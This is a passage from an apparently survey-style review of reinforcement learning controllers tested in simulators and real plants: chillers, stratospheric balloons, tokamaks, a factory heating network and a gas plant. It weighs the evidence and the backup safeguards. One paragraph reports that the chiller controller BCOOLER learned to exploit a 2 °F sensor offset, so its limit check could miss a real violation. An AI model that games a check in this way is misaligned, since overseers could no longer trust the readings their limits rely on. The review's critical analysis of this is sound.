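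More specific simulators also leave out relevant effects. The power-grid study calculates the balance of flows at each hour after the generators have lost output, but it doesn't simulate the first seconds, when the grid's frequency drops and protective devices may disconnect more equipment. The study can therefore show that its policy can prevent overloads in the calculated flows, but not that the grid would survive long enough for the policy's commands to help. In CityLearn, the recorded demand stays the same whatever the controller does, whereas real residents might react to a high bill or a dead battery.

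Tolerance studies can only reveal a controller's weaknesses to changes in the parameters that engineers thought to vary. The water-tank tests changed the inflow and outflow rates, so they could not show what happens when a valve sticks or the level sensor freezes.

These models also leave out most of the people and equipment around the controller. A real plant has alarms, and backup controllers or operators may take over before a limit is reached, so a failure in simulation might not lead to an accident. But operators and backup controllers can also create new problems, for example if an operator restarts a pump at a bad time, or a backup returns control to the policy when the plant is in a state that was not covered in training.

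## Trials and operation in real plants

In a working plant, other software usually checks a policy's commands, conventional controllers carry them out, and staff can switch the policy off. A trial therefore tests the whole system, and a good result may be due as much to these safeguards as to the policy.

### Chiller plants on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane, a building controls supplier. One took place at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A learned controller called BCOOLER ran the chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the buildings. Each trial lasted three months, between the warm and cool seasons.

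BCOOLER had no simulator to train in, so it learned from the plant's records and retrained every day. Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and numbers of pumps, that obeyed 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. The program discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, using a wider margin where the networks' predictions differed more. It usually picked the best remaining combination, but 5 per cent of the time it picked one with less certain predictions in order to gather data.

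The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned before the trials. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch between controllers and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the other building. Weather and equipment are unlikely to explain the difference, since both controllers ran the same plant in the same season.

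Conditions kept changing. Dirt and mineral scale make chillers less efficient until someone cleans them, and temperature sensors drift, then jump when recalibrated. Some sensors stuck at one value or gave impossible readings. Luo and colleagues think the varied weather makes it more likely that the savings would last all year. However, BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, which would occur together in a heatwave. In both conditions, the equipment ran near its maximum, which left fewer control options.

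In one case, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as robustness to a miscalibrated sensor, which is correct if the chiller's thermometer read too high. But if the pipe's thermometer read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F and the limit check would have missed the violation.

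Control returned to Trane's rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no permissible command. The latter happened because some of the limits contradicted each other, and the engineers had to relax them. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off, and someone at Trane had to flip a switch before it could resume. BCOOLER kept within the limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Luo and colleagues don't report how often control reverted or how they treated the hours that followed. If they left those hours out, the savings apply only to the conditions in which BCOOLER kept control.

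### The unclear record on data centres

Google's data centres are a well-known example of learned cooling control, and Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used there. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control.

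Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with model predictive control that uses a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a large commercial data-centre system that learned a linear model of the cooling through safe random exploration, then used model predictive control to plan each command. It did not learn a policy. BCOOLER is a borderline case because its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, or three control steps. It still counts as reinforcement learning because it learned the value of actions from their results and used those values to improve its policy.

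### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. It measures the wind only along its own path, and forecasts for the rest of the sky can be wrong. Loon trained its policy on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, so the main difference between training and real flight was the wind.

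*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports two tests of learned controllers against StationSeeker, Loon's conventional controller. In July 2019, two balloons flew above Peru, one with each controller. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout, and neither needed human help. The second test lasted 39 days over the Pacific, where learned controllers flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total. They kept the balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which makes the result more convincing.

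Loon then moved the policy into normal operations, but the company closed in 2021. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build both controllers. He mentions a safety layer around the neural network but does not report how often it intervened or list incidents.

Even with no serious failure in 3,000 flight hours, the true failure rate could be about one per 1,000 hours, or nearly five failures in a 200-day flight. The task also leaves room for error, since a balloon that drifts away can often return on another wind.

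### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot gas. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to step in.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) tested policies on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and at a preset moment the policy took over all 19 control coils, sending 10,000 commands a second. In the first demonstration, the root-mean-square error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 centimetres over 0.9 seconds, within the goal of 2 centimetres. The researchers did not run a conventional controller on the same task, so the result shows that the policy was accurate but not that it was more robust than the usual method.

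The researchers anticipated two disturbances and trained the policy for both. They varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution in training, over ranges taken from past experiments. This helped the policy keep the boundary error to 1.4 centimetres when they heated the plasma with a particle beam, which raised its pressure. The coils' power supplies could also get stuck when a current changed direction, so the researchers penalised currents near zero during training. The policy learned to raise the voltage and move the current through zero quickly.

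Tests on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, show more clearly what can happen under conditions that training has not covered well. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, ran their policies at the end of other groups' experiments to avoid disturbing them. In the simulator, the plasma had always cooled during an episode. In one real run with stronger heating, the policy held the plasma's centre in place, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Another policy had trained on a reference plasma with only short 2-megawatt bursts of heating. Under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, its errors grew, then disappeared when the heating stopped.

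For the next session, the researchers kept the simulated temperature and density constant within each episode but varied them between episodes. The new policies kept the boundary within about 1.5 centimetres of its target. Changes in heating and injected fuel pellets had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre. The new training probably accounts for much of this performance, though the policies also used a different reference plasma and fewer sensors. The error statistics come from 11 runs and cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each, to exclude brief disturbances. They therefore describe steady accuracy, while the evidence on disturbances comes from recordings of individual runs.

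*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports simulations as well as trials in which a learned controller took over vertical position control on the real machine. In simulations of four past runs, the same policy corrected the starting error within about 19 milliseconds each time, without retuning. It overshot most on the run it had been trained on.

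### A heating network and a gas plant

A research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, produced a rare published disappointment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a policy that ran the factory's heating network. The network has a boiler, a storage tank and two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the policy switched equipment on or off and chose between preset temperatures. It did better than the usual rules over 90 simulated days, but not over three days in the factory:

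| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, policy | Factory, rules | Factory, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

Three days is short, and the two factory runs began from different temperatures, so the small difference in cost may mean nothing. A temperature shortfall three times as large is harder to dismiss. The simulator had matched measured electricity and gas use to within 6 per cent in a two-day check, but a model can get total energy use right and still predict the wrong temperature in a tank. Several of the simulator's fitted parameters had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for some other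 error.

The largest recent industrial case has less public documentation. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement learning agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run the unit that removes acidic gases with a solvent called amine, which the plant then cleans with steam. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed a 10 to 15 per cent reduction in amine and steam use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

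A commercial gas plant is a more demanding setting than a research factory because mistakes can interrupt production. But savings alone don't show which disturbances the agents faced or how often operators had to take over.

### Separating the policy from its safeguards

Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once a month and a backup controller catches 99% of them. The plant would then have an accident about once every eight years. A three-month trial would probably end without an accident, even though the policy had issued three dangerous commands.

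Subbotin and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of a policy without its backup. DIII-D has a separate, faster controller that keeps the plasma from drifting up or down, and it can stay on while the policy runs. They turned this controller off partway through one run and control was no worse afterward, which is good evidence that the policy could control the plasma without it under those conditions. This test would be hard to repeat at Fadhili, where the agents work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply.

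Engineers can also use conventional rules for decisions that a policy handles badly. The time horizon of BCOOLER's networks was too short for deciding when to start or stop a chiller, because each chiller could switch at most once every two hours. The engineers therefore wrote rules for that decision. The trials were too short to test the system with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much each safeguard contributed.

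A backup only helps if something triggers it. In Darmstadt, the usual control rules took over if the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45 °C during production, but the heat was supposed to arrive at 70 °C. This threshold protected the equipment better than the customers, because the policy could deliver water that was much too cool without triggering the backup. The backup also returned control to the policy automatically once the temperature recovered, so a policy with a persistent fault could repeatedly push the tank to its limit. Trane's manual switch avoids this, but someone has to be there to use it.

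Degrave and colleagues warn that their tokamak control policies may not avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. They recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system for any machine that can't tolerate disruptions.

Retraining makes a track record harder to interpret. BCOOLER's three months of results come from a long series of slightly different controllers, and good results from one version do not guarantee that the next is safe. Before deploying a new version, the engineers ran a few dozen kinds of check on whether its predictions made physical sense, such as whether it predicted that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. Early versions failed such checks because they ignored the proposed settings and predicted energy use from the current conditions alone.

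### Weak comparisons and missing failures

There is little evidence from homes so far. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials in residential buildings. They ran each type of controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. After adjusting for weather, reinforcement learning saved 20.9 per cent of the heat pump's energy compared with a fixed thermostat setting (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 38.3), and model predictive control saved 18.1 per cent (4.4 to 30.9). These intervals are far too wide to rank the two controllers. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, which probably accounts for some of its saving, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times.

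Field trials can also overstate savings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reviews 80 papers on field trials of advanced controllers, including reinforcement learning, in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the controller ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from the rest. In the paper's simulated example, a controller lets one room cool down and appears to cut that room's heating bill by 18 per cent. The neighbouring rooms then need more heat, so the whole building saves only 1.5 per cent.

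The chiller trials avoid this error because BCOOLER ran the whole plant. But its reward counted only the plant's energy use, and warmer water can make fans elsewhere in the building work harder. If the researchers measured savings the same way, they would have missed any extra energy the fans used.

Most of the favourable accounts come from the organisations that built the controllers, and companies have little reason to publish trials they abandoned. The TCV paper reports successful demonstrations but not the success rate across all attempts. The public accounts of the chillers, the balloons and the gas plant lack a full log of overrides and near misses, which would help an outside engineer judge robustness more than another savings figure would.

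The trials are also limited by their length. A fault that occurs once every ten years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring during a three-month trial, and half that chance of occurring on a day when BCOOLER is in control. Longer operation would provide more evidence about such accidents, but would help much less with sabotage. None of these accounts describes a deliberate attack, so the evidence on attacks still comes from simulated buildings and grids.
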